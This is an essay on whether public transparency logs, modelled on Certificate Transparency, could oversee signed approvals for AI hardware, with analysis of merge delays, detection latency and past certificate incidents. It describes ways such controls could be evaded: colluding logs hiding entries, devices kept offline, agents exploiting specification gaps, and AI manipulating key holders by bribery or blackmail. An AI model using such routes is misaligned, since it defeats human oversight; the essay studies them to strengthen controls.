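# Transparency logs for AI safety approvals: how long abuse takes to detect, and whether logging prevents it or only deters it

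## What is signed, what is logged and what a log promises

A transparency log is a public record that its operator can add to but cannot alter or shorten without somebody noticing. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency (CT), the system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Such logs could also serve AI safety, because several proposals for controlling advanced AI depend on approvals, which are signed statements that hardware accepts as permission to run a program or apply a safety specification. The signing authority, whose key makes approvals valid, might sign something harmful by mistake, under pressure or on purpose. If every approval has to appear in a public log, outsiders can find the harmful ones, but only after they are signed and possibly after somebody has used them. The log's value therefore depends on how long detection takes and on whether the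 threat of exposure deters the authority from signing harmful approvals.

### Hardware that checks a proof before it acts

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro propose the most ambitious version of such hardware in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). Their proposal relies on the fact that a proof can be very hard to find and still very easy to check. A checker that covers all of mainstream mathematics fits into about 300 lines of Python. An AI system that nobody understands or trusts could therefore propose an action or a program and find a proof that it meets a formal specification, which is a precise statement in a logical language of what must hold. A small trusted device would check the proof and let the action through only if every step is valid. They call this arrangement a provable contract; "proof-checking hardware" is a plainer name for the device. The idea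 of a program that carries its own proof goes back to the computer scientist George Necula's work in the 1990s.

They would apply it very widely. In one of their scenarios, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make it and spreads it with drones. Under provable contracts, the data centre's chips would not run an AI program without a certificate of safety, and neither the DNA synthesis machine nor the drones would operate without a proof. A further layer, the provable meta-contract, would govern how people create and change the contracts, for instance through a voting procedure.

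They write that compliance is then ensured "not by fear of sanctions from a court" but because the device physically cannot carry out an action that breaks the contract. Three months later, in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) contrasted this strong sense of "provable" with the weak sense of persuading a judge.

Nobody has deployed this proposed hardware, and Tegmark and Omohundro themselves say that some of its components do not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI chips and places enforcement inside the hardware among the least mature. It repeats an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. A related device, a security processor that would sit beside an AI chip and enforce rules on it, had an early demonstration in November 2024, but according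 to the forum survey *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* no project to build it was active by early 2026. Even location tracking, a far simpler function, was still the subject of a bill in the US Congress in November 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the chip industry's association had called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but that a congressman said Nvidia had privately told him it could meet them.

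The closest thing to a working version is the Airlock, a software sandbox described in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026). It carries out an AI agent's request to make a payment or a booking only if the request comes with a valid proof. Its code is published. Cruder forms of approval, without proofs, are common in policy proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, six of which include an authority's approval before a training run, chips that need a licence to work, or both.

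### Who decides what the proof has to show

A proof checker establishes that an action meets its specification, but not that the specification is good. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep writing the specifications, with help from AI, and argue that people need to understand only the specification and the checker. In a later talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that AI systems could already write both code and proof from a human specification, with success rates between 27% and 82% depending on the programming language. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the risk lies in the specifications, which people still write.

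Ciliberto and colleagues give a homely example of what can go wrong there. A travel contract requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates and destinations to match. Every booking can then come with a valid proof, and the traveller ends up with a useless trip. What the contract lacks is a property they call adequacy:

$$\rho(w,s) \wedge C(s) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Safe}(w)$$

Here $w$ is the world as it is and $s$ is the set of records the checker works from. $\rho(w,s)$ means that the records describe the world correctly, $C(s)$ that they satisfy the contract, and $\mathrm{Safe}(w)$ that the world has the protection people wanted. The checker enforces only $C$. If $C$ leaves something out, the implication fails and the checker goes on accepting valid proofs of the wrong property. Proving the implication helps, but somebody also wrote the formula for $\mathrm{Safe}$, and the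 proof does not show whether it captures what they meant. One cannot count on such a gap staying harmless because, as Ciliberto and colleagues point out, an agent that optimises within the clauses pushes exactly where they differ from the intended protection.

The Alignment Forum essay *limitations on formal verification for ai safety* argues that proofs hold for systems of symbols and not for the physical world. Its example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software would not fail through its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk on Mars missions. A commenter replied that the proposals are for something narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That seems a fair reply, but such a guarantee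 depends entirely on the list of pathogens, which somebody has to approve.

The hardware also needs a way to tell the official list from a forged one, usually a digital signature. The device stores a public key and accepts only specifications signed with the matching private key. Tegmark and Omohundro say little about who would hold that private key. They compare their scheme to drug regulation, with standards "agreed upon by society" and automatic enforcement. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which models a licensing scheme for AI chips, explicitly places the governing authority in the signing key and notes that the hardware cannot judge whether harm has occurred. A regulator might hold the key, or several representatives might share it so that a minimum number must agree. Designs for AI chips with updatable rules take a similar approach, as in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled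 Guarantees* (2025).

Hardware that works as intended cannot run a program that lacks a valid proof, but no physical constraint stops a regulator from signing a specification with a loophole, which the hardware will then enforce as written. Tegmark and Omohundro warn, in a passage about nuclear launch rules, that AI systems could manipulate small groups of people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail. The holders of a signing key are such a group. Sharing the key among more people makes manipulation harder, but once enough of them agree, only the prospect of exposure restrains them. The scheme is meant to work without the fear of sanctions, but it still depends on that fear when people decide what the machines must prove.

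### How a transparency log works

Browsers have long faced the same problem with website certificates. A certificate ties a site's name to a cryptographic key, and the browser accepts it because an organisation called a certificate authority (CA) has signed it. Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* (2014) explains that there are several hundred CAs and any of them can vouch for any site. In 2011, intruders obtained fraudulent certificates from the Dutch CA DigiNotar, and the signatures on them were valid. Google, where Laurie worked, developed Certificate Transparency (CT) in response to failures of this kind.

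The Certificate Transparency project's guide sets out the steps. The submitter, usually the CA, sends a log a draft of the certificate containing a marker that makes browsers reject the draft. The log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is a promise to publish the entry within a fixed period, usually 24 hours. The CA puts the SCT into the final certificate. Chrome and Safari require at least two SCTs. Monitors, which are people or programs that read the log, check new entries for certificates that should not be there. A site's owner can subscribe to a monitor and be notified whenever a certificate for that site appears. In a log of AI approvals, the signing authority would take the CA's role and the proof-checking hardware would take the browser's.

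A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, keeps the log's operator from deleting an entry unnoticed. It relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short string and makes it infeasible to find two files with the same string. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one string remains. The log signs this string, called the root, which changes if even one letter of any entry changes.

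The technical specification of CT, also known as RFC 9162, works through a log with seven entries. In it, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, label the hashes of the first six entries $a$ to $f$ and that of the seventh $j$. With $H$ for the hash function, the rest of the tree is:

$$g=H(a,b),\quad h=H(c,d),\quad i=H(e,f),\quad k=H(g,h),\quad l=H(i,j),\quad \text{root}=H(k,l)$$

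To prove that the fourth entry is in the log, the operator supplies $c$, $g$ and $l$. The verifier hashes the entry to get $d$, combines $c$ and $d$ into $h$, then $g$ and $h$ into $k$, then $k$ and $l$ into the root, and compares the result with the signed root. This proof needs three strings, and one for a log of a billion entries would need about thirty. A similar proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Before the seventh entry arrived, the root was $H(k,i)$. Anyone given $i$, $j$ and $k$ can recompute both that root and the new one. If the operator had altered or dropped one of the first six entries, no set of strings would produce both roots.

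All this shows what is on the record, but not whether it should be there. According to RFC 9162, the logs "do not themselves prevent misissuance", but they ensure that interested parties can detect it. The detecting is left to site owners and other monitors. In 2014 Laurie made the stronger claim that if browsers reject unlogged certificates, it becomes impossible to misissue one without detection. The RFC's wording is more accurate, because an SCT means that monitors have had some time to notice a bad certificate, but perhaps none of them looked, or the CA refused to revoke it. Laurie was more cautious about binary transparency, which logs downloadable programs and so is more like a log of AI approvals. He said it would not stop a program from being malicious, but would make the program visible for analysis.

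### Prevention, detection and deterrence

Suppose that at hour 0 a signing authority signs a specification that lets dangerous behaviour pass. For example, the specification is meant to keep AI programs from ordering the synthesis of dangerous pathogens, but its list leaves one out. The authority submits the approval to a log, and at hour 1 the hardware begins to accept it. At hour 5 a program orders the missing pathogen, with a valid proof that the order meets the specification. At hour 30 a monitor reads the log entry, notices the omission and raises the alarm.

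Detection means that someone able to object recognises the approval as bad. Here the detection latency, the time from signature to recognition, was 30 hours. Prevention means that something stops the approval before anyone can use it, so the dangerous behaviour never happens. Here it failed with the order at hour 5, 25 hours before the alarm. The exposure window, during which the bad approval is usable, opened at hour 1. If the authority revokes the approval at hour 40, the window closes after 39 hours, which stops further orders but not the one at hour 5. The alarm at hour 30 could have led to prevention only if the hardware had still been waiting to act on the approval. Ciliberto and colleagues make much the same distinction between compensation, which deals with the consequences of a failure, and the question of whether the failure can occur at all.

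Deterrence works before hour 0, when the authority decides not to sign a bad approval because it expects someone to find it and expects to suffer for it. In the example, deterrence failed only if the authority knew about the gap when it signed, since there is nothing to deter in an honest mistake. The log cannot record what the authority knew. Successful deterrence is just as hard to observe, because the log looks equally clean whether an authority was deterred or never meant any harm.

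The log can expose the signature only if everyone sees the same entries. A dishonest log could show the hardware a version that contains the approval and show monitors a version that does not, and both versions would be valid hash trees. Laurie thought in 2014 that nobody would need to trust the log, because its users could compare the signed roots they received. RFC 9162 leaves that comparison outside its scope and concludes that one has to treat each log as a trusted third party. Requiring SCTs from several logs makes this deception harder, because the signer would need the help of all of them.

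The hardware must also refuse any approval that has not been logged. Otherwise an authority with something to hide would skip the log and give the approval directly to whoever wanted it.

People must also be able to read the entries. A log that held only the hash of each specification would prove that the authority had signed something at hour 0, but not show what it had signed. Even the full text may not be enough, because only a reader who knows what the list should contain can notice the missing pathogen. A site's owner, by contrast, can easily recognize a certificate that nobody ordered.

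## The merge delay between a log's promise and publication

Before anyone can read an entry, the log has to publish it, and a website certificate can be in use before that happens. Issuance runs in this order:

1. A site's operator requests a certificate, and the CA checks that the applicant controls the site's name.
2. The CA signs the draft certificate, called a precertificate, and submits it to several logs.
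3. Each log returns an SCT.
4. The CA copies the SCTs into the final certificate, signs it and sends it to the site.
5. The site starts using the certificate, and visitors' browsers accept it.
6. Each log adds the entry to its hash tree and publishes the new root. Monitors can now see the entry.

The maximum merge delay (MMD) is the longest time a log may take to get from step 3 to step 6. Steps 4 and 5 take only seconds or minutes. If the MMD is 24 hours, a certificate can therefore work for most of a day while only the CA, the log operators and the certificate's holder know about it.

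At step 5 the browser counts SCTs but does not look for the entry in the log. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires SCTs from two logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days and from three for a longer-lived one, and at least two of the logs must have different operators. Chrome refuses a certificate that does not meet these requirements. According to DigiCert (2026), one of the large CAs, Google's rules also required CAs to start entering every precertificate and final certificate in at least one log by 15 June 2026.

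### Why logs give a promise and not a proof

In *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (Educated Guesswork, 2023), the security engineer Eric Rescorla describes a stricter design, which he thinks was the original intention. The log would first add the certificate to its tree, and the site would then receive the certificate with a proof of inclusion that browsers could check. But the CA would have to wait for the next tree. If a log publishes a tree every $T$ hours and requests arrive evenly, the average wait is $T/2$ and the longest is $T$. One tree a day means an average wait of 12 hours and a maximum of 24, at a time when CAs were issuing certificates within seconds. A new site could perhaps tolerate that, but an established site that had let its certificate expire might be unavailable for a day.

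CAs had little reason to accept such a delay. CT does not make a CA's own customers safer, since an attacker can try another CA, and its main effect on the CA is to make misbehaviour harder. Google could threaten to have Chrome reject unlogged certificates only once nearly all sites had logged ones, because otherwise Chrome would have stopped working for much of the web. Google needed the CAs' cooperation first, so it offered them a version of CT that took them almost no time and required no changes from their customers.

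The MMD makes the log's promise checkable by setting a deadline. Without one, an operator that had left out an entry could always say it would add it later. After the deadline, an SCT signed by the log but with no matching entry is evidence that the log broke its promise.

Honest log operators miss the deadline too. If submissions arrive faster than the log can add them, clearing the backlog can take longer than the MMD. In November 2023, the data centre housing several logs run by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, lost all power, and by Rescorla's account thousands of certificates missed their deadline. Browser makers can stop trusting a log that misses its deadline, but a missed deadline alone does not show whether the operator hid a certificate or had a power cut.

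### What an SCT leaves unproved

Rescorla objects that with SCTs, browsers check only that a log promised to include a certificate, not that it did. Suppose a dishonest CA issues a certificate for somebody else's site, and dishonest logs supply the SCTs but never add the entry. Browsers will accept the certificate, and the site's owner won't find it by watching the logs. Under Chrome's rules, the CA would need at least two such logs, run by different operators.

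Colluding parties could evade a browser rule requiring proof of inclusion for any certificate older than the MMD, because they choose the timestamps and can make the certificate look new every time. Asking a log for a proof also reveals to the log which site the user is visiting, and Transparency.dev's *SCT Auditing Revisited* (2024) says this is why browsers do not check by default. Browsers also never made the comparisons of signed roots that Laurie had counted on in 2014, since they have no ordinary way of finding each other. Rescorla concludes that an SCT is in effect a countersignature, a second party's statement that it has seen the certificate. On this view, the hash tree adds little to what the browser can rely on.

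After he published this, a member of the Chrome team pointed out that Chrome does check some SCTs. This practice, called SCT auditing, began in March 2021 according to Hardenize's *Chrome removes one Google log requirement from CT policy*, and it allowed Google to drop its rule that one SCT had to come from a Google log. Chrome selects a small share of connections and asks Google whether it has a record of the SCT, without revealing exactly which one. If Google should have a record of it but doesn't, Chrome uploads the certificate, the SCTs and the site's name. Chrome sends these details for every sampled connection if the user has chosen enhanced protection, and sends nothing if the user has turned protection off.

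Sampling works much better against a certificate in wide use than against one aimed at a few people. If Chrome checks a fraction $p$ of connections and an attacker uses the certificate on $n$ of them, the chance of at least one check is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000, for illustration, 100 connections give about a 1% chance, and about 7,000 give a 50% chance. Rescorla adds that an attacker who controls the victim's network could block the report to Google. Even a successful check comes too late for the user whose connection Chrome sampled, because the browser has already accepted the certificate. With a 24-hour MMD, a missing entry also isn't a violation until a day after the timestamp.

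Google also tests the logs directly. In its *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, Google asks operators to accept submissions under a special Google root certificate so that it can measure the merge delay. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes near-real-time checks that certificates appear and that the tree stays consistent. Engineers aim to respond to an incident within 24 hours. These tests catch slow and faulty logs, but they would probably miss a log that failed to publish only one particular certificate on time.

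Rescorla still considers CT very useful, partly because many bad certificates are mistakes that nobody is trying to hide. Collusion looks like a bigger worry for AI approvals. A CA that wants to hide a certificate has to find two willing log operators, but a national signing authority might be able to order operators in its own country to cooperate. Hardware that checked only for SCTs would then act on an approval that no outsider could see.

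### Logs that publish before they answer

The 12-hour wait in Rescorla's example comes from publishing one tree a day, and logs can now work far faster. Valsorda (2024), in *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API*, announced a log design developed with the free CA Let's Encrypt. Sunlight collects submissions, adds them to the tree once a second, and returns an SCT only after the entry is in the tree. The CA waits about 0.7 seconds on average and 1.5 at most. Cloudflare's version, Azul, does the same and typically responds in one to two seconds.

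Sunlight and Azul are static logs, which store the tree as fixed files that anyone can copy, whereas older logs compute each answer from a large database. This design makes static logs cheaper and helps monitors. Aas (2025) writes in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that readers repeatedly overloaded Let's Encrypt's older logs by trying to download everything. When operators limited download speeds to protect their servers, monitors found bad certificates more slowly.

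Browser policies now set separate limits for the two kinds of log. Apple allows an MMD of up to 24 hours for older logs, which follow the original 2013 specification, and up to one minute for static logs. Google also sets a one-minute limit for static logs, and according to Cloudflare, Chrome allows 24 hours for older ones. In normal operation, logs typically add new entries every few seconds. The 24-hour limit matters during an outage, or when an operator deliberately uses all the time allowed.

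The limit for static logs is not zero, even though they publish first. Google had earlier proposed ten seconds in *Upcoming policy and log list schema changes to support static-ct-api logs*. A Cloudflare engineer asked why the limit was not zero. DeBlasio (2025) replied for the Chrome team, in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, that a log could reserve a place in the tree and issue the SCT before filling it. Even when the entry is already in the tree, copies elsewhere on the network take a moment to update.

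Chrome opened applications for static logs in April 2025, but at first it also required one SCT from an older log. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping that condition seven months later, and the current policy no longer contains it. Let's Encrypt scheduled the shutdown of its older logs for February 2026, but Google said it would accept new logs of the older kind through at least 2026, so the 24-hour limit is still in force. A certificate becomes public as soon as any of its logs publishes it, so one SCT from an older log and one from a static log should make it public within a minute. A CA that picks two older logs can still delay publication for a day without breaking the rules.

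These changes make honest logs faster but do little about dishonest ones. An SCT from a static log includes the entry's position in the tree, which makes the promise easier to check. Browsers still accept the certificate without checking the promise, and a dishonest log can sign a position that it never fills. Replying to Valsorda's announcement, Laurie welcomed the design as a step towards replacing SCTs with proofs of inclusion, which he said he had always wanted.

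### Certificates that start as log entries

*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, would make that replacement. It reverses the usual order, so that a CA certifies a site by logging it. To issue a certificate, the CA adds an entry to its own log and signs the new state of the tree, which certifies everything in it. It then sends this state to cosigners, outside services that check that the CA has only added entries. Some cosigners also keep a public copy of the log. The finished certificate contains the site's details, a proof of inclusion, and the signatures of the CA and the cosigners. The browser checks the proof itself. There is no SCT and no merge delay, because the certificate does not exist until its entry is in the tree.

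The draft also describes a smaller version for up-to-date browsers. The browser downloads selected hashes from the CA's tree in the background, after their cosignatures have been checked, so the site has to send only the proof.

Merkle Tree Certificates are mainly meant to reduce the amount of signature data sent. Signatures that can withstand quantum computers are large. One common type takes 2,420 bytes, compared with as few as 64 for signatures used today. At that size, two SCTs and the CA's signature would add 7,260 bytes to every new connection. With Merkle Tree Certificates, one signature on the tree can cover a whole batch of certificates.

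Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) states that it will be impossible to issue a certificate without including it in a public tree. That seems slightly too strong, because the proof shows only that the entry is in a tree the CA has signed. Whether the public can read that tree depends on the cosigners. If all the cosigners a browser relied on colluded with the CA, they could sign a tree without publishing it. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends largely on how many cosigners each browser requires and who they are. *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Apple has settled on three cosignatures and a maximum validity of seven days.

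These certificates are not yet in general use. Chrome and Cloudflare are trying them on real traffic, backing each one with an ordinary certificate. According to slides from Transparency.dev, the experiment uses only the version without signatures, so it has not yet tested outside cosigners. Clements (2026), in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, announced that CAs and log operators could apply from July 2026 to test their cosigners with Chrome. Google plans to start public issuance with existing log operators in the first quarter of 2027 and to admit more CAs from the third quarter. Zorz (2026), in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*, reports that Cloudflare wants its own CA to begin issuing them early that year. Let's Encrypt (2026) has more than €1 million from the Sovereign Tech Agency to build such a CA by the end of 2027. The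 pressure to move is growing, since in December 2026 Cloudflare (2026) brought forward its deadline for complete protection against quantum computers from 2029 to 2027.

A log of AI approvals could skip the promise from the start. CT needed it because CAs were already issuing certificates in bulk and would not slow down. Aas notes that Let's Encrypt alone now issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013. A signing authority for AI hardware would presumably sign far fewer approvals, and each should be able to wait a few seconds for publication. The hardware could refuse any approval without a proof of inclusion and enough cosignatures. Because the proof would come with the approval, the device would not have to contact the log and reveal what it was about to run.

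Chrome stops requiring SCTs if an installation has gone 70 days without security updates or a fresh list of logs. This makes sense for a browser, because an old list would eventually block legitimate sites, but it would be dangerous in AI hardware. The hardware would start to accept unlogged approvals after 70 days without a connection, and an owner with something to hide could easily keep it offline that long.

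### The same bad approval with a day's delay and a minute's

In the example of the incomplete pathogen list, the alarm came 30 hours after the signature, too late to stop the order. Suppose that the logs returned their SCTs at hour 1 and that the hardware trusts SCTs as a browser does. The detection latency $L$ is then

$$L = s + m + n$$

where $s$ is the time from signature to SCT, $m$ the time from SCT to publication, and $n$ the time from publication until somebody recognises the approval as bad. If the logs use a full 24-hour MMD, the entry appears at hour 25 and the monitor needs 5 hours, so $L = 1 + 24 + 5 = 30$. The table compares this with a one-minute MMD, assuming that the monitor is no faster and that revocation again takes 10 hours after the alarm.

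| Event | 24-hour MMD | One-minute MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Authority signs | hour 0 | hour 0 |
| Logs return SCTs, hardware accepts the approval | hour 1 | hour 1 |
| Entry becomes public | hour 25 | 1 minute after hour 1 |
| Program orders the pathogen | hour 5 | hour 5 |
| Monitor raises the alarm | hour 30 | 1 minute after hour 6 |
| Authority revokes the approval | hour 40 | 1 minute after hour 16 |

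Cutting the MMD from 24 hours to one minute shrinks the exposure window from 39 hours to about 15, but the order goes through either way. With the 24-hour MMD, no monitor could have stopped it, because the entry appeared 20 hours after the order. With the one-minute MMD, the entry was public for almost four hours before the order, so a faster monitor might have stopped it if someone could also withdraw the approval at once.

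The MMD limits only $m$, and $s$ can be longer than an hour. Petcu (2026), in *certSIGN*, reported 14 certificates from the CA certSIGN whose last SCT came more than 48 hours after the certificate's start date, and in one case almost seven days after. When a submission to a log failed, the CA relied on manual retries with no time limit. The oldest of these certificates dates from April 2024, but the problem became known only in February 2026, when Google's team reported one of them. Browsers that require SCTs would have rejected these certificates in the meantime, so the delay did little harm. The case still shows that signature, SCT and publication can be days apart, so any rule about waiting times has to specify which of them the wait is measured from.

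With a one-minute MMD, faster logs would barely shorten detection time. The monitor needs the five hours after publication to fetch the specification, read it and notice which pathogen is missing. Five hours may be optimistic for a list that only a specialist can judge.

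## From publication to notice and withdrawal

In the example of the incomplete pathogen list, the monitor needed five hours to read the entry and the authority needed ten to revoke the approval. Those two round numbers cover three different jobs. Somebody has to notice that the entry exists, somebody has to decide that it is bad, and somebody has to stop devices from acting on it. If the hardware accepts an approval as soon as the logs have returned their SCTs, the exposure window $W$ is

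$$W = m + n_1 + n_2 + r$$

Here $m$ is the merge delay, $n_1$ the time from publication until someone able to object sees the entry, $n_2$ the time that person takes to judge it, and $r$ the time from that judgement until the approval stops working. The earlier $n$ equals $n_1 + n_2$. With a 24-hour MMD, the example gives $24 + 5 + 10 = 39$ hours, as before. The time from signature to SCT is not counted, because the hardware refuses the approval until the SCT is issued.

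The sum holds only if the log publishes the entry as promised. If the log never publishes it, which *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) calls an omission attack, the window lasts until the certificate expires or is discovered some other way.

### How bad certificates came to light

In 2011 there was no log where people outside DigiNotar could check the certificates it issued. *Black Tulip*, the final report by the security company Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), dates the first fraudulent certificate to 10 July. DigiNotar had an automatic test that compared issued certificates with its office records, but the test had stopped working. When it ran again on 19 July, it showed a mismatch. Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), lists batches of 128, 129 and 75 certificates that DigiNotar revoked by 27 July.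 DigiNotar missed a certificate covering Google's sites because its serial number was not in the company's records.

An attacker used this certificate to intercept traffic to Google, almost all of it from Iran. Requests to check the certificate rose quickly from 4 August and had come from roughly 300,000 internet addresses by the time DigiNotar revoked it on the evening of 29 August. A Gmail user had raised the alarm on 28 August after Chrome refused the certificate. Chrome made an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites, which the attacker apparently hadn't expected. The public alarm came 49 days after the certificate was signed, and revocation took about one more day. Detection could easily have taken longer if the attacker had picked a site without that extra check.

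The intruder also had administrator rights on the machines that held DigiNotar's records, and somebody had deleted or altered entries there, so Hoogstraaten and colleagues could not treat a clean record as evidence that nothing had happened. A log on servers run by others removes much of that doubt if browsers refuse certificates that are not in it.

By 2015 such logs existed, and Chrome required them for one class of certificate that involves extra identity checks. At about 19:20 GMT on 14 September, a CA belonging to Symantec signed a precertificate of this class for google.com that Google had not requested. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reported on 18 September that Google had found the entry in the logs and blocked the precertificate's key in Chrome. It does not give the time when Google noticed the entry, but noticing, judging and blocking together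 took at most four days. The precertificate came from an internal test and was valid for only one day, so it had expired before the public heard of it.

Symantec then reported 23 test certificates covering five organisations. Google's staff soon found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work" (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). A further audit by Symantec found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* dates the practice from April 2009 to September 2015. For most of that time nobody required CAs to log anything, and Sleevi thought wider logging might have revealed the problem sooner. However, Symantec's first investigation missed the extra certificates that Google found, even though they were already in public logs.

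Logging did not protect the users of jabber.ru, the largest Russian service for the chat protocol XMPP. In 2023 somebody used new certificates from Let's Encrypt to intercept its encrypted connections at two hosting providers in Germany. *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode* (ValdikSS, 2023) reports that the interception was discovered because the attacker failed to replace one of these certificates before it expired. *On the jabber.ru MITM attack*, by Snikket, another XMPP project, says the interception lasted at least 90 days and possibly six months. According to *The Certificate Transparency Visibility Gap* (Ristic, 2026), Let's Encrypt has always logged all its certificates, so the entries were public the whole time, but no one was checking them. Ristic works for a company that sells monitoring, but the fact that an expired certificate, not the logs, exposed the interception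 supports him.

Let's Encrypt may have followed its procedures. It checks whether an applicant controls the site, and someone who controls the network in front of the server can pass that check. Only the owner could have told the attacker's certificates from ordinary renewals. ValdikSS suspected a lawful wiretap that the hosting providers were required to set up. *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident* also considers a state the likely culprit, while Snikket leaves the question open.

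A well-equipped owner can also miss an entry. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a small Croatian CA, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the IP address of a Cloudflare service that looks up site names for millions of devices. Cloudflare admits in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that it should have caught them, since it runs logs itself and offers customers a monitor that sends alerts. That monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Cloudflare also had too many legitimate certificates to review by hand, lacked an adequate filter, and had left alerts off for some of its domains because they were so noisy. Outsiders noticed the certificates in September 2025.

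Fina said it had entered the wrong address during internal tests, and Cloudflare found no sign of misuse. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's products did not trust Fina by default, though Microsoft's did. Cloudflare calls the detection lucky. Most programs that use its look-up service do not require SCTs, so Fina could have issued working certificates without logging them.

### How quickly and completely monitors read the logs

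Some programs read new log entries within minutes. For *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018), Scheitle and colleagues invented 11 site names with 12 random characters each and revealed them only by obtaining certificates. The first person or program to look up one of these names must therefore have found it in a log. The first look-ups came between 73 seconds and about three minutes after the log entry. Networks belonging to Google, Amazon and two hosting companies looked up all 11 names, and most of these networks began within 12 minutes. Dozens of other networks looked up only a few names, nearly always more than an hour after publication, probably because they processed the logs in batches.

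A look-up shows only that a program has read the entry. People who could object to the entry depend largely on monitors, the services that site owners use to search the logs, to learn about it. In *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested six monitors. Every day for 52 days in early 2020, they asked each one for the certificates of about 4,000 randomly chosen domains. They had no complete list for comparison, so they pooled the results, removed doubtful entries and counted the certificates each monitor had missed.

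The best monitor, crt.sh, failed to return 8.4% of 964,050 certificates on at least one day when it should have, and the worst failed to return 65.7%. These figures partly measure delay, because they count a certificate that appeared late as missing. Eventually, crt.sh returned every certificate, but Facebook's monitor never returned about 40% of them, and Entrust's never returned about 54%. Almost all the late certificates appeared within two days at the two fastest monitors, six days at crt.sh and 15 days at Censys. At Entrust, 99% of those that appeared at all did so within 34 days.

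Some of the causes were trivial. Entrust's search stopped after 5,000 results, and Facebook's search lost certificates when the results ran to several pages. Entrust's search was also case-sensitive. An attacker could have requested a certificate for facebook.com in mixed case, which browsers would accept, and a lowercase search would have missed it.

These measurements are more than six years old and cover searches, while many owners rely on alerts. Facebook fixed the page fault when Sun and colleagues reported it, but then capped its results at 10,000, and Google has suspended its monitor. The percentages therefore can't be taken as current failure rates, but the weakness in the design remains. Kong, James and colleagues, in *CTng* (2026), count 13 organisations that run monitors, and point out that CT has no defence against a monitor that overlooks a certificate or colludes with an attacker.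 Sun and colleagues propose that independent "watchers" compare the monitors with each other, much as their own test did.

The volume of records explains many of the gaps. The logs took in about 6 million new records a day in 2018 and 15 million in 2022. There would be far fewer AI approvals to log, so anybody could keep a full copy and receive each new entry within seconds. Site owners also have trouble picking out a few suspicious names among thousands, and that problem would mostly disappear. But an AI approval has no obvious counterpart to the site owner, who has a direct interest in watching for one particular name. Unless somebody is assigned to read every entry, each possible reader can assume that someone else has read it.

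### From notice to judgement

Judging a website certificate usually means comparing its log entry with a list of certificates that the owner has ordered. Even this can take days if the warning reaches the wrong people, as it did in the Fina case. Somebody posted about the certificates on Hacker News at 05:23 UTC on 1 September 2025. Two reports reached Cloudflare's programme for security researchers on 2 and 3 September, and staff misjudged both. Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, then set out the evidence on a public mailing list. Cloudflare's team picked up a public report at 10:59 on 3 September, replied after 34 minutes and declared an incident at 12:08. That was almost 55 hours after the first post, but only 69 minutes after a report reached the people who could make the decision.

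Within about a day of Zhang's message, list members and others had also pointed to a suspicious certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle, and to Fina certificates for private network addresses and for site names containing spaces. One member said it would take a while to list all the CA's faults. Outsiders could have found these certificates earlier with the same public search tools.

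A program can find some bad entries if somebody can write down what they look like. Scheitle and colleagues used simple text patterns to search the logs for names that imitated five well-known services, then looked through the results themselves. They found more than 126,000 likely fakes, 63,000 of them aimed at Apple's customers. For AI approvals, a program could compare each new specification with the previous one and flag every deletion. That would catch a pathogen's removal from the list, but not the absence of one that had never been on it.

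AI systems would probably do much of this reading, and they may well be faster than a specialist. They would still need a standard to judge by, and two competent biologists can disagree about whether a list needs another entry. Until someone settles the dispute, the hardware keeps accepting the approval.

Attackers can read a log too. A machine that apparently obtained Scheitle and colleagues' invented names from a log then probed 30 ports, or points of entry, on two of their computers, probably for malicious purposes. The danger is greater with a faulty specification, because the log entry itself may show what the specification fails to forbid. If the approval is already in effect, someone who wants to exploit the gap can start reading at the same time as someone who wants to close it, and does not have to convince anyone before acting.

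### Stopping an approval that already works

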